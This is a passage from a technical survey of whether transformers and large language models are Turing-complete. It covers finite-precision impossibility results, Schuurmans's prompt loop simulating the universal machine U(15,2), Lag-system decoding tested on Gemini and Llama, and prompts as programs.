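One reason is the position encoding. Qiao and colleagues use the common rotary encoding, which represents the distance between two tokens as a set of angles. After rounding, these angles repeat with some period C, so distances d and d + C have the same encoding.

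The other reason is that attention turns scores into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If the exponentials for additional copies of a token round to zero, the copies have no effect. Otherwise each exponential is at least 10^−q, so if the text contains more than 10^(2q) matching copies, their sum exceeds 10^q and becomes infinite. Every weight in that attention head then becomes zero, and the head contributes nothing, with or without another C copies.

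Qiao and colleagues apply this argument layer by layer. They conclude that, once k is large enough, the transformer is in the same final state after k copies of a block as after k − C copies, whatever text follows. It must then write the same tokens in both cases, one after another. Chain of thought does not help, because the two chains are identical even though the two sums have different answers.

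The theorem as stated covers tasks that have a different answer for every number of repetitions. Its proof also covers x#x, because it holds for every continuation. For large k, a string of k ones followed by # and another k ones gets the same answer as a string with only k − C ones on the left. A scaling family can decide x#x in one pass, so the failure here comes from the fixed precision.

The proof may not apply to real models as it stands, because it depends on particular rules for rounding and overflow. Ordinary floating-point numbers cover a much wider range for the same number of digits, so a running sum would typically stop growing long before it overflowed, and the proof would need a different argument. The inputs can also be extremely long. For a model with 30 layers and three decimal places, the bounds in the proof guarantee failure only after 190 billion repetitions if the period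 C is as long as it can be. Models make arithmetic mistakes on far shorter inputs, so those mistakes must have other causes.

This limit is consistent with Li and Wang's result. Their transformer also has constant precision, but unlike a single fixed transformer, it gets a new position encoding whenever the tape becomes longer. Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent made of finite-precision transformers and an external memory is not subject to the limit.

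### Exact numbers and the influence of one token

Would exact numbers solve the problem? Qiao and colleagues prove that, if a text of n tokens changes in one place other than the last, the scores from which a transformer with L layers chooses its next token change by at most a constant times

(ln n)^(L−1) / n.

The constant depends on the transformer but not on the text.

The bound exists because attention in a fixed model of this kind cannot concentrate on one token in a very long text. The attention scores lie between −S and S for some fixed S, so no token among n can receive a weight greater than e^(2S)/n. After one layer, the effect of the change on position j is therefore at most proportional to 1/j. In the second layer, the last position takes in the changed token and the later tokens that the change has slightly affected. Adding up 1/j over these positions gives about ln n, and the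 weights again divide the total by n. Each further layer contributes another factor of ln n. Qiao and colleagues also construct transformers that reach the bound up to a constant factor, so it cannot be much improved in general.

With two layers and a constant of 1, the bound is about 0.007 for 1,000 tokens and 0.000014 for a million. With 30 layers, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until the text has more than 10⁶² tokens. The bound describes what happens as the text grows without limit, and doesn't usefully restrict a deep model at any length that people will ever use.

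The bound leads to two negative theorems, each with its own conditions. Both concern a single set of weights with exact numbers and an unlimited window, and both apply to tasks in which small changes to arbitrarily long inputs can change the answer. A change is small if the number of changed tokens grows at most in proportion to n^α, where n is the input length and α is some constant below 1. Arithmetic is such a task, because replacing a single + with * can turn a result of 1 into 0. Tracking the five objects and checking whether a string has an even number of 1s are also such tasks.

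The first of the two theorems assumes that the model chooses every token by a clear margin, meaning that the token's score exceeds the runner-up's by at least some fixed amount, however long the text is. Under this condition, no fixed transformer can give correct answers at every length. If two long inputs differ in one token and have different answers, the model's outputs must differ somewhere, and up to that point it has written the same text for both. At the first difference, it must choose different tokens for the two inputs from almost identical scores, so the margin must be tiny in at least one case. A chain of thought would have to reflect the changed token before it could help.

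Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers can still track the five objects with a linear chain, because they use a form of hard attention, which can select a single token from a text of any length. The margin matters most when a program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, since near-ties then often cause errors. A program that always picks the token with the highest score works with any margin, however small.

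The second theorem therefore drops the margin and asks how likely training is to produce a transformer that is correct at every length. The answer is a probability of exactly zero, on two further conditions:

- Training must involve continuous randomness, so that the final weights have no chance of landing exactly on any particular value or within any other set of zero volume.
- The number of acceptable chains of thought for an input of length n must grow more slowly than roughly the square root of n^(1−α).

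The proof uses the output biases, the fixed numbers the network adds to each token's score. For each pair of acceptable chains, the difference between two of these biases must lie in an interval that shrinks as n grows, or the model can't be correct. If there aren't too many pairs, the intervals together allow almost no correct choice of biases, and in the limit they allow none. When arithmetic has one prescribed way of writing out each calculation, each input has only one acceptable chain, so the second condition holds.

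Qiao and colleagues call these conditions reasonable, but the second seems doubtful for ordinary language models, because the number of ways to phrase a derivation can easily grow exponentially with its length. The first condition fails for any model on a real computer, because its weights have only finitely many possible settings. If even one of these settings worked, training could find it with nonzero probability. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this and state that neither theorem carries over to finite precision.

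A probability of zero also doesn't mean that no such transformer exists, since someone might construct one by hand. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether infinite-precision transformers are Turing-complete without any of these assumptions. They don't count the theorem on softmax attention by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues as an answer, because they class it with results for inputs of limited length. If Turing-completeness is possible without the assumptions, the transformers that achieve it must have margins that shrink towards zero on some inputs as the text gets longer.

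## Building a universal computer from a fixed model and an external memory

The theorems about a single fixed transformer apply to a model that reads its whole input and everything it has written so far. Schuurmans built a system in which the model reads only a short prompt at a time, however much tape the simulated machine has used, because the tape is stored outside the context window. In each cycle, a small program puts one symbol from the tape into a prompt, the model writes a short answer, and the program uses the answer to update the tape and choose the next prompt.

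### The stored-instruction loop

The design follows the stored-program computer that John von Neumann described in 1945, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. The language model acts as the processor. The memory is a dictionary, a table that stores a value under each name. To simulate a Turing machine, it stores the symbol on each square of the tape under that square's number, the head's position under `i`, and one prompt for each state of the machine. The text under `op` is always the next prompt.

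A cycle has five steps:

1. The program takes the text under `op`. If this is the word "halt", the program stops.
2. Wherever the text contains a pattern such as `@[i]`, the program replaces it with the value that the dictionary holds under that name.
3. The program sends the completed prompt to the language model, which writes an answer.
4. Wherever the answer contains a pattern such as `%[i]`, the program again puts in the value from the dictionary.
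5. The program carries out the assignments in the answer, so that `x="1"` stores a 1 under the name `x`. It then carries out any instruction such as `i+=1` or `i-=1`, which raises or lowers a number by one.

The main loop is about ten lines of Python. The program replaces `%[i]` with the head's position before it changes `i`, so the new symbol goes on the square that the head is about to leave.

The program fills in the `@` patterns before the model reads the prompt. The model copies the `%` patterns into its answer as plain text, and the program replaces them afterwards. The model therefore never handles an address. Whether the head is on square 2 or square 2,000,000,000, the prompt contains only the symbol on that square, and the answer contains only `%[i]`. This keeps the number of different prompts finite, which the proof requires.

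The machine changes state in the same way. If the answer contains `op="%[C]"`, the program looks up the prompt for state C and stores its full text under `op`. Schuurmans likens this to the first assembly languages of the 1940s, in which programmers used readable labels to mark where a program should continue.

### Holding the interface to finite-state operations

To keep the program between the model and the memory from being universal by itself, Schuurmans allowed it only operations that a finite automaton could perform, mostly matching simple patterns in text. Two features of the loop seem to break this rule.

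One is that the head's position can grow without limit. The number needs more and more digits, but adding 1 to it takes a fixed number of states. An automaton can read a binary number from the right and write the new digits as it goes, keeping track only of whether it still has a 1 to carry. It turns 0111 into 1000 by changing three 1s to 0s and the 0 to a 1, then copies any remaining digits. Two states are enough however long the number is, and subtraction works the same way with a borrowed 1. Python stores whole numbers of any size, so the counter doesn't overflow as a 64-bit counter eventually would.

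The other feature is nesting, in which one `@` pattern contains another. The prompts use it to read the symbol under the head, because the program has to look up the head's position and then the symbol stored there. If patterns could be nested to any depth, the substitutions could simulate a context-free grammar. Such grammars can describe, for example, brackets that open and close correctly at any depth, which no finite automaton can keep track of. The prompts never nest more than two deep, so two rounds of substitution are always enough.

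The program replaces the `%` patterns in a single pass and does not replace patterns inside the prompts it inserts. The prompt for state A refers to B and the prompt for B refers to A, so a program that also replaced those patterns would never finish.

The restriction doesn't cover the dictionary's lookup. To find the value stored under a long number, the dictionary has to check whether two long strings are the same, which is the x#x problem that no finite automaton can solve for strings of every length. It is reasonable to assume a memory can do this, since ordinary computers also find data by address, but it gives the system an ability that Turing's machine, which moves only to neighbouring squares, doesn't need. The restriction also doesn't settle which part of the system makes it universal, because even finite-state operations can form a universal computer when a loop repeats them on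 an unlimited store.

### A universal machine with 15 states

Schuurmans simulated U(15,2), a universal Turing machine with 15 states, A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1, with 0 also serving as the blank. Neary and Woods (2009) presented it in *Four Small Universal Turing Machines* as the smallest known universal machine with two symbols. A two-symbol machine of this kind with only three states cannot be universal, because an algorithm can decide whether any such machine halts.

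The next table gives all the rules of U(15,2). An entry such as "1 → C" means the machine writes 1, moves right and enters state C, and a left arrow means it moves left. The machine starts in state A.

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 → B | 1 → A |
| B | 1 → C | 1 → A |
| C | 0 ← G | 0 ← E |
| D | 0 ← F | 1 ← E |
| E | 1 → A | 1 ← D |
| F | 1 ← D | 1 ← D |
| G | 0 ← H | 1 ← G |
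| H | 1 ← I | 1 ← G |
| I | 0 → A | 1 ← J |
| J | 1 ← K | halt |
| K | 0 → L | 1 → N |
| L | 0 → M | 1 → L |
| M | 0 ← B | 1 → L |
| N | 0 ← C | 0 → O |
| O | 0 → N | 1 → N |

Almost all the complexity is on the tape, so the rules alone don't look like a computer. Neary and Woods proved that the machine is universal by showing that it can simulate bi-tag systems, which can simulate any Turing machine. A bi-tag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step it deletes one or two symbols from the front of the string and adds others at the end, so the string circulates like the queue in Li and Wang's transformers.

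The tape of U(15,2) holds the bi-tag system's rules on the left and its current string on the right. Each symbol is coded as a row of 01 pairs, with three pairs for the first symbol and eleven for the second. To find the right rule, the machine crosses off the pairs at the front of the string one by one, marking off one place in the list of rules for each. When it runs out of pairs, it has reached the rule, and it copies the result to the end of the string. Simulating t steps of a Turing machine this way can take on the order of t⁶ steps on U(15,2).

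In earlier versions of the work, Schuurmans simulated Rule 110, a row of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates according to its neighbours. Rule 110 is universal in a weaker sense, because the row must start with an endlessly repeating pattern. U(15,2) needs only a finite amount of writing on an otherwise blank tape, which makes it a more convincing computer.

### How one state becomes one prompt

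Each of the 15 prompts begins with the same introductory text, which the program splices in from the name `boot`. It consists of 13 worked examples of the kind of question that the model has to answer. The rest of the prompt expresses one row of the table. For state B, it starts with the rule for reading a 0:

`result = " op="%[C]" %[i]="1" i+=1 "`

This means that the machine should go to state C, write a 1 and move right. The following line replaces this result with the rule for reading a 1, but only if the symbol under the head is 1. When the symbol is 0, the program has already put it into the condition, and the model reads:

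`if 0==1 then result = " op="%[A]" %[i]="1" i+=1 "`

The last line is `$result`, and the model must continue the text with the current value of `result`. Since 0 does not equal 1, the correct answer is the rule that sends the machine to state C. With a 1 in place of the 0, the condition would be `1==1`, and the correct answer would be the rule that sends the machine to state A.

### Four cycles

Suppose the tape contains 1, 0, 0, with the head on the first square and the machine in state A. The squares are numbered from 0, so the dictionary holds 1 under the name 0, and 0 under the names 1 and 2. The next table shows the parts of the memory that change. Its `op` column gives only the state's letter, although the dictionary holds the whole prompt.

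| Cycle | State and symbol read | Model's answer | Tape afterwards | `i` | `op` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | A |
| 1 | A reads 1 | `op="%[A]" %[i]="1" i+=1` | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | A reads 0 | `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1` | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | B |
| 3 | B reads 0 | `op="%[C]" %[i]="1" i+=1` | 1, 0, 1 | 3 | C |
| 4 | C reads a blank | `op="%[G]" %[i]="0" i-=1` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | G |

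In the first two cycles, the machine writes back the symbols it has just read, so only the head's position and the prompt can change. In the third cycle, `i` is 2, so the program looks up square 2, finds a 0 and puts it into the condition in the prompt for state B. The model outputs the rule for reading a 0. The program replaces `%[C]` with the text of the prompt for state C and `%[i]` with 2, stores a 1 on square 2, and only then raises `i` to 3.

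The dictionary has no entry for square 3 yet. Schuurmans treats every missing square as blank, so the machine reads a 0. It writes a 0 there, moves left to square 2 and enters state G. Although the new symbol is the same as a blank, the dictionary now has one more entry than at the start. The tape can keep growing like this without any change to the model, the prompts or the loop.

These four cycles don't compute anything useful, because 1, 0, 0 is not the code for a program. To run a program, somebody would first have to write the rules and data of a bi-tag system onto the tape in Neary and Woods's code. The same 15 prompts would then run it.

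### Why 29 model calls are enough for the proof

Schuurmans proves by induction that the loop and U(15,2) match at the start of every cycle. Before the first cycle, the dictionary contains the machine's tape, `i` contains the position of the head, and `op` contains the prompt for state A. If the two match at the start of a cycle and the model correctly answers the prompt for the current state and symbol, the program writes the right symbol, moves the head in the right direction and stores the right next prompt. The two then still match at the start of the next cycle.

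The last step is to check that the model always gives the correct answer. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but the machine does the same thing in state F whichever symbol it reads, so the prompt for that state needs no condition and there are 29 cases. In one of them, state J reading a 1, the correct answer is the instruction to halt. Schuurmans sent all 29 prompts to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters fine-tuned to follow instructions, and every answer was correct.

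Testing the language model on 29 prompts covers every input it will receive in this system, because even a computation of a trillion cycles would only repeat those prompts. Schuurmans also set the temperature to zero, the setting for always taking the most probable token. If this makes the decoding deterministic, a prompt answered correctly once will be answered correctly every time. With random sampling, 29 correct answers would not prove that later answers would also be correct, and even a very small chance of error would probably spoil a long enough computation.

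This system is fixed in Cui and colleagues' sense, because only the dictionary and the number under `i` grow. The same system also works for every program, whereas many other universality proofs require a new network for each Turing machine. To run a different program, a user of this loop only has to change what is on the tape.

The 29 correct answers are more impressive as a step in a proof than as a test of the model. The introductory text contains the exact question and answer for 13 of the 29 cases, so the model only needs to find and copy those answers. In the other 16, it has to apply the pattern to combinations of states, symbols and moves that the examples don't include. The proof doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its answers, and a table with 29 entries could replace the model, so it is unclear how much credit the model deserves for the result.

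### What made the construction brittle

Schuurmans had the most trouble with conditionals, and sometimes had trouble with the values of variables too. Because "if, then, else" instructions were unreliable, each prompt first states the result for a 0 and then overrides it if the symbol is 1. The terse notation, with its `@` and `%` signs, is unpleasant to read, but he found that the prompts seemed to work only if they were compact.

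The same weakness influenced the choice of machine. Neary and Woods also designed a universal machine with six states and four symbols, which has only 24 combinations of state and symbol. With four symbols, each prompt needs three conditionals in a row, which Schuurmans couldn't get to work directly. He could have split each state into several artificial ones with a single conditional each, but this would have made the construction much harder to follow.

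The proof still holds for the model Schuurmans tested, because he checked every case that can occur. He writes in his conclusion that "large language models are already computationally universal", but he verified only one. For another model, or a new version of the same one, someone would have to run the 29 tests again and might have to rewrite the prompts. He expected better models to make this easier.

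### An agent with transformers built for the task

Qiao and colleagues define an agent that looks more like current software. It has two transformers, a decision module and an execution module, and a memory module that stores one string of symbols. Four simple tools connect them. One checks whether the agent should stop, another selects the text for the execution module, a third writes the result to memory, and the last extracts the final answer. Qiao and colleagues prove that for every Turing machine there is an agent of this kind that gives the same output on every input on which the machine halts.

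Their agent stores the whole situation of the simulated machine in its string. After the four cycles above, the tape was 1, 0, 1, 0, with the head on the third square in state G. The string would be 1 0 ⟨G⟩ 1 0, with the state immediately before the symbol that the machine is about to read. In the proof, the state is a binary number between two marker symbols. The agent would carry out the next step as follows:

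- The decision module reads the whole string and checks whether it contains the code for the halting state. It doesn't, so the agent continues.
- A tool cuts out the part around the head, 0 ⟨G⟩ 1.
- The execution module applies the rule for state G reading a 1, which is to write a 1, move left and stay in G. It writes the replacement ⟨G⟩ 0 1.
- Another tool puts the replacement into the string, which becomes 1 ⟨G⟩ 0 1 0, and adds a blank at each end so that the head always has room to move.

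The agent needs at most t + 1 such cycles for a computation of t steps. The transformers have a constant number of layers. Their width grows with the number of states times the number of tape symbols, because the execution module has a unit for each combination. The number of attention heads and the precision grow only with the logarithm of the number of states. One reason is that the module must copy the state's number in binary, which takes only ten digits for a machine with a thousand states. None of these properties of the transformers depends on the length of the input.

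The decision module has to read a string of any length, but only to detect whether a certain symbol occurs. It is therefore not covered by the same researchers' theorem that a finite-precision transformer fails on long inputs, which applies to tasks such as counting repetitions. Qiao and colleagues design the module's attention so that when the symbol occurs, the scores for all other symbols round to zero. A single match then receives all the weight, no matter how long the string is. If there is no match, the attention head contributes nothing, even if its sums overflow.

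The decision module's window has to hold the entire memory, which Schuurmans's loop does not require, so the agent is not a fixed system by the standard of Cui and colleagues. This looks easy to fix, because the execution module already computes the new state from a short piece of text, and a tool could check at that point whether the machine has halted.

The memory also grows by two blanks per cycle, whether or not the machine needs the space. A machine that runs for a million steps on ten squares of tape would leave about two million blanks in the agent's memory. Qiao and colleagues claim in the main text that the running time is proportional to the number of steps plus the input length, but in the appendix they prove only that it is polynomial in these quantities. The polynomial bound is the safer claim because the decision module rereads the growing string in every cycle.

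The four tools are the same for every Turing machine, but the transformers differ because their weights encode the target machine's rules. If the target is a universal machine, one agent can run all programs. Qiao and colleagues also show that a single transformer can play both roles if the prompt contains an extra symbol to distinguish them. They design the weights by hand for the proof, whereas Schuurmans used a model that Google had trained for other purposes.

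### Neural Paging and the choice of what to load

Choosing which stored text to load is much harder for an agent working on a large project than for a Turing machine, whose head moves only one square at a time. In *Neural Paging*, Chen and Liu (2026) treat the context window as a computer treats its fast memory. They divide the stored text into blocks of equal size and add a separate network, the page controller, to choose which blocks to keep in the window, remove or fetch. The language model only has to reason about the blocks it is given.

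Chen and Liu's universality theorem is a small part of their paper. At each step, the controller fetches the block that contains the head, the model applies the machine's rule, and the controller writes the block back. If a block has B tokens, attention takes on the order of B² operations per step, so T steps take on the order of T · B². Chen and Liu describe the theorem as a "constructive restatement" of earlier results, including Schuurmans's, and only sketch the proof. They don't specify any weights or prompts that would make a model apply the rule.

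The theorem assumes that the controller can always fetch a block by its exact address. Many agents instead search by similarity of meaning, which may return the wrong passage. Chen and Liu propose storing an address token in each block, but a finite vocabulary can label only finitely many blocks this way, so an unlimited tape would eventually need longer addresses and larger blocks. The theorem also requires only that the memory grow with the input, which is too weak. A machine that uses S squares of tape needs at least S/B blocks of B squares each, and a memory that grows more slowly than this will run out of room.

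The paper's new material concerns page faults, which occur when the model needs a block that isn't in the window. If the order of requests is known in advance, the best method is to remove the block whose next use is furthest in the future. In real systems the order is unknown, and a common rule is to remove the block that has gone unused for longest. In Chen and Liu's simulations, with 64 blocks and room for eight in the window, the best method had a fault on 12.1% of requests and the common rule on 22.6%. Removing the least frequently used block was much worse, at 57.7%, because blocks that had been used often earlier stayed in the window after the agent no longer needed them.

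A language model adds a complication, because the text in its window affects what it will ask for next. Chen and Liu measure this with a number β, the largest fraction of requests that can change when the agent switches from one loading rule to another. If a rule has at most c times as many faults as the ideal method on a fixed series of requests, and the window has room for K blocks, they prove that over T requests

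faults ≤ c × (faults of the ideal method) + (c + 1)(K + 1)βT.

The bound is very loose. In their simulations, c and K are both 8, so the last term is 81βT. At β = 0.02, the smallest nonzero value they tested, this already allows 1.62 faults per request, although a request can cause at most one. They found that the bound held at every nonzero β, but this was guaranteed. For multi-step mathematics, they estimate that β is at most 0.05, based on a judgement about the task rather than a measurement.

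The simulations use artificial series of requests, with no language model and no trained page controller. The gap between 12.1% and 22.6% leaves room for a learned controller to do better than the common rule. Chen and Liu have not yet tested whether a learned controller would do so, or whether fewer page faults would lead to better answers.

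## Using the model's own text as the memory

Schuurmans's 2023 system uses a Python program to manage the exchange between the model and the memory. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, concede that this weakens the earlier result, because the program does part of the computing. They therefore removed the dictionary and the pattern matching. In their new system, the memory is the input followed by everything the model has written.

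### Reading at the front and writing at the end

Suppose a model has a window of four tokens and the text is ABCDEFG. In standard decoding, the model reads the latest four tokens, DEFG, and writes the next token after G. It never reads A, B or C again. Schuurmans and colleagues instead give the model the first four tokens, ABCD. Its output still goes after G, and the window then moves forward one token to BCDE. They call this generalised autoregressive decoding. It is identical to standard decoding as long as the whole text fits in the window.

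The paper acknowledges that its method "might seem peculiar". The model was trained to predict the token right after ABCD, but here its output goes several positions later. The prompt must therefore make the model treat the tokens in the window as something to look up rather than a passage to continue.

The program can delete a token once the window has moved past it. The text then works as a queue, with tokens removed from the front and added at the back.

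Schuurmans and colleagues also define extended autoregressive decoding, in which the model may write more than one token before the window moves. It keeps writing until it produces a special halt token, which the program discards. Language models already end their answers with such a token, so this requires no new ability.

### A Lag system, step by step

The logician Hao Wang described the same kind of process in 1963. His Lag systems are a variation on the tag systems that Emil Post studied in the 1940s. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite set of rules of the form x₁…x_N → y. In each step, it finds the rule whose left side matches the first N symbols of the string, adds y to the end, and deletes the first symbol. It stops if no rule matches or if a rule produces a halt symbol.

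A language model with a window of N tokens and deterministic decoding fits this description exactly. Each text that can fill the window is the left side of one rule, and the model's output for that text is the right side.

Here is a toy Lag system that reads two symbols at a time. Each symbol is the letter a, b, c or d, with or without a star. The system adds the first of the two letters to the end, with a star if the second letter has one and without a star otherwise. The eight symbols form 64 possible pairs, each with its own rule. The following table shows six steps, beginning with a star on c.

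| Step | Symbols read | Symbol added | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | `a b c* d` |
| 1 | `a b` | `a` | `b c* d a` |
| 2 | `b c*` | `b*` | `c* d a b*` |
| 3 | `c* d` | `c` | `d a b* c` |
| 4 | `d a` | `d` | `a b* c d` |
| 5 | `a b*` | `a*` | `b* c d a*` |
| 6 | `b* c` | `b` | `c d a* b` |

After four steps, the letters are back in their original order, but the star has moved from c to b. Two steps later it is on a. The star itself is the system's only record of where the star is, and the system never reads more than two symbols at once.

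### One symbol out, or two

Each step of the toy system deletes one symbol and adds one, so the string always has four symbols. A string of n symbols from an alphabet of K can take only Kⁿ forms. Within Kⁿ steps, the system must therefore either stop or return to an earlier string, and if it returns to one, it repeats the same cycle forever. The toy system returns to its starting string after 12 steps.

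An ordinary program can therefore run any system of this kind for Kⁿ steps to decide whether it halts. Because no algorithm can decide this for a universal machine, a system that adds only one symbol for each symbol it deletes cannot be universal, whatever its rules or window size.

Schuurmans and colleagues prove that such systems, with a window of two symbols, can still simulate every linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine that never leaves the part of the tape that held its input. Cui and colleagues show that a fixed transformer that adds one token and drops one in each step has exactly the same power as a Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to the input length, so it can decide x#x.

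For this result, Cui and colleagues construct a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and a window of two tokens. The next part of the network uses the outputs of the two heads to identify the pair of tokens in the window, and the last part looks up the answer for that pair. This design can implement any table of rules that gives one output symbol for each pair.

A user could get more room by adding blank symbols to the input, but would have to know beforehand how many the computation will need. No algorithm can work this out for every program, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem.

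The string must therefore be able to grow during the computation. Schuurmans and colleagues put a marker, #, at the end of the simulated tape. When the machine's head moves onto the marker, a rule replaces it with two symbols, a blank square and a new #. All other rules produce one symbol. They prove that these rules, with a window of two symbols, are enough to simulate every Turing machine.

The rules are simple enough not to require a neural network. A 4-gram model is a table that gives the probability of each token after every sequence of three tokens. Schuurmans and colleagues show that, with extended decoding, even such a table can simulate any Turing machine. Neither a table nor a transformer with a fixed window can do so with generalised decoding, because the string can't grow.

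### How a queue imitates a tape

In the simulation, each symbol in the string stands for one square of the tape. It records the 0 or 1 on that square, the machine's state if the head is there, and sometimes a mark that helps move the head.

After the four cycles of U(15,2) described earlier, the tape was 1, 0, 1, 0, with the head on the third square in state G. As a string, this is `1 0 1G 0 #`. The machine next writes a 1, moves left and stays in state G. The Lag system takes ten steps to do this, and the table shows the important ones.

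| Steps taken | String | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `1 0 1G 0 #` | |
| 3 | `0 # 1 0 1G←` | The head's square has its new symbol and a mark for a left move |
| 7 | `1G← 0 # 1 0G` | The square to its left has received the state |
| 8 | `0 # 1 0G 1` | The old square has lost the state and the mark |
| 10 | `1 0G 1 0 #` | The string is back in order |

In general, a move to the left takes 2n steps for a string of n symbols, which is two full turns of the queue.

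Moving right is much harder. Each step replaces the first symbol in the window with a new version, which can depend on the symbol to its right but not on the one to its left, because that one has already gone to the back of the queue. Information therefore travels only to the left.

The queue is circular, though, so a mark that keeps moving left eventually reaches the square to the right of where it started. In the toy system, the star starts on c and reaches d after nine steps. The hard part is recognising that it has arrived and keeping it there.

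Schuurmans and colleagues compare their solution to the hands of a clock. One mark stays on the square that the head is leaving. A fast mark circles the string to the left, and a slow mark moves one place left for each lap of the fast one. Eventually the slow mark is directly to the right of the stationary one, so both are in the window together. A rule for this pair sends a signal around the circle, and when it reaches the slow mark, that square becomes the head's new position. The fast mark alone would not work, because the signal travels at the same speed and would never catch up with it.

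One complete move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps. For a string of 1,000 symbols, this is almost a billion, compared with 2,000 for a move to the left. The queue in Li and Wang's transformers is much faster because their model can use the symbols at both ends, whereas the model in the Lag system can use only the two at the front.

### The tests on Gemini and Llama

Proving that an existing model is universal in this way requires showing that it follows every rule of a universal Lag system. Schuurmans and colleagues translated U(15,2) into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. The 2023 proof needed only 29 cases. Most of the additional rules move marks around the queue, whereas the Python program in the 2023 system could move the head by adding or subtracting 1.

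The researchers tested Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. Because the symbols would be clumsy to write out in full, they gave each one a two-token code. Every prompt begins with the same system prompt, which consists of copies of the full list of rules, and ends with the two symbols at the front of the string. The model has to find the matching rule and write its right side, which takes two or four tokens.

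Schuurmans and colleagues found a suitable system prompt "after some experimentation". With the temperature set to zero and the random seeds fixed, the model answered correctly for all 2,027 rules. As in the earlier proof, no other prompts can occur, however long the computation runs.

Lewandowski and colleagues later used a smaller version of the universal Lag system, with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. All but 14 of the rules produce a single symbol. The number 14 matches the table for U(15,2). The machine enters seven of its states (A, B, C, L, M, N and O) by moving right, so it can arrive at the end marker in any of these. The other symbol in the window is then the first square of the tape, which holds a 0 or a 1, which gives 14 combinations. The 2024 paper counts 16 exceptions, but extra rules for situations that never arise would not harm the proof.

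Lewandowski and colleagues first carried out this proof on Gemini-1.5-Pro-002, but Google has since deprecated the model, so other researchers can no longer check the result. They repeated it on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They also claim universality for untrained networks, using a different method.

Lewandowski and colleagues found the system prompt for Llama with an automated search. The search started from a plain-language description of the task, tested the model, and used the rules the model got wrong to improve the prompt. With the final prompt, a temperature of zero and fixed random seeds, the model followed all 1,857 rules. The researchers promise to publish the prompt and the program that checks it.

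Tuning the prompt on the same cases used to test it is harmless here because there are no other cases. In most machine-learning research it would be a serious mistake, because the result might not carry over to new cases. Since the test includes no new cases, it shows little about how well Llama would follow rules that the search had not prepared it for.

### Why the negative theorems do not apply

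Qiao and colleagues proved that a single transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with an unlimited context window and chain of thought. A model that reads only two symbols at a time can do better. The next table compares what the model reads in each case and what happens to the rest of the text.

| Arrangement | What the model reads in each pass | What happens to the rest of the text | Power |
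|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decoding, fixed window | The latest N tokens | The model never reads it again | Finite automaton |
| Unlimited window, finite precision | The entire text | There is no rest | Not Turing-complete |
| Generalised decoding, fixed window | The first N tokens | It reaches the window in turn, but the string cannot grow | Linear space |
| Extended decoding, fixed window | The first N tokens | It reaches the window in turn, and the string can grow | Universal |

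With an unlimited window, the model has to find the relevant tokens in an ever longer text by itself, and its finite precision eventually makes it confuse some texts with others. In the Lag system, the program always gives the model the two relevant symbols, so each step is equally hard for the model however long the string is.

Standard decoding with a fixed window fails for a different reason: the model only ever uses the most recent part of the text. The same trained model can be part of a universal system if the program moves the window to the other end of the text and lets the model write one or two symbols at a time.

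The theorems are compatible because they concern different triples (T, D, C), in Cui and colleagues' notation. A limit on one triple doesn't necessarily apply to another, even if both contain a transformer.

### Is the string an external memory?

Schuurmans and colleagues call their language model "unaided". Lewandowski and colleagues write that their proof on Llama works "without any external memory beyond the operational string being processed", which is the text in the queue.

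Given this qualification, the string is an external memory if that term means storage outside the context window. The string can be far longer than the window, so most of it can be outside the window at any moment. A program has to store it, write to one end and read from the other. Cui and colleagues treat this program as a context manager like any other.

The new system has no memory with addresses, so it doesn't need the lookup that no finite automaton can perform. At each step, the program for the queue copies the first two symbols into the prompt, adds the model's answer to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. It has to examine the text only to recognise the halt token. This makes it much harder to argue that the program does the computing, although the program still has to keep a string of any length in perfect order and supply the system prompt every time.

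Storing the string requires nothing special, since all chat software stores the conversation somewhere. But standard software does not send the oldest part of a conversation to the model and append the reply to the end. The claim that language models are universal without additional mechanisms is correct only if we count this unusual way of moving the window as part of ordinary decoding.

### Prompts as programs

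The main theorem of *Ask, and it shall be given* also concerns one model that can run every program. For every computable function, there is a finite prompt that makes this single, finite-size transformer compute the function on every input. Pérez and colleagues design a transformer for each Turing machine, whereas here the transformer is fixed and only the prompt depends on the task.

The prompt is a program in a simple language for a machine with two tapes, A and B. An instruction can move a head one square, write a 0 or a 1, halt, or jump to another instruction depending on the symbol under a head. For example, this program inverts the bit under the head on tape A:

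- 0: if the square on A holds 1, go to instruction 3
- 1: write 1 on A
- 2: halt
- 3: write 0 on A
- 4: halt

The transformer runs the program in its chain of thought. It first writes out the steps of an imaginary process that puts the input on tape A. It then records each step of the computation and uses this record to restore the machine's state when needed. If a Turing machine takes t steps, the chain of thought needs at most about t log t tokens.

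Qiu and colleagues explain why the theorem isn't trivial. The transformer can't have memorised all computable functions, because there are infinitely many. A finite prompt can't list the answers for infinitely many inputs. The procedures that turn the input into tokens and extract the answer run for too little time to do the computation themselves.

Applying the method of Pérez and colleagues to a universal Turing machine also gives one transformer that can run any program in its input. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of such a transformer follows from earlier results in a similar way. They contribute a simple, explicit design with good bounds on the number of tokens and the precision it needs.

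This is a scaling family by Cui and colleagues' standard, because both the window and the precision have to grow with the input and the computation. The weights are also designed by hand, so the theorem does not show whether Llama or Gemini could run such a program. The proof on Llama concerns an existing model, but the system prompt in that proof never changes, and the queue holds both the program for the task and its data.

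Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that universality guarantees that a prompt exists for any computable behaviour, so a model's failure at a task can in principle count as a failure of prompt engineering. Their proof supports this only for extended decoding, with a suitably coded text in the queue and possibly billions of calls to the model. It doesn't apply to someone who types a question into a chat window, because a model with standard decoding and a fixed window remains a finite automaton whatever the prompt.

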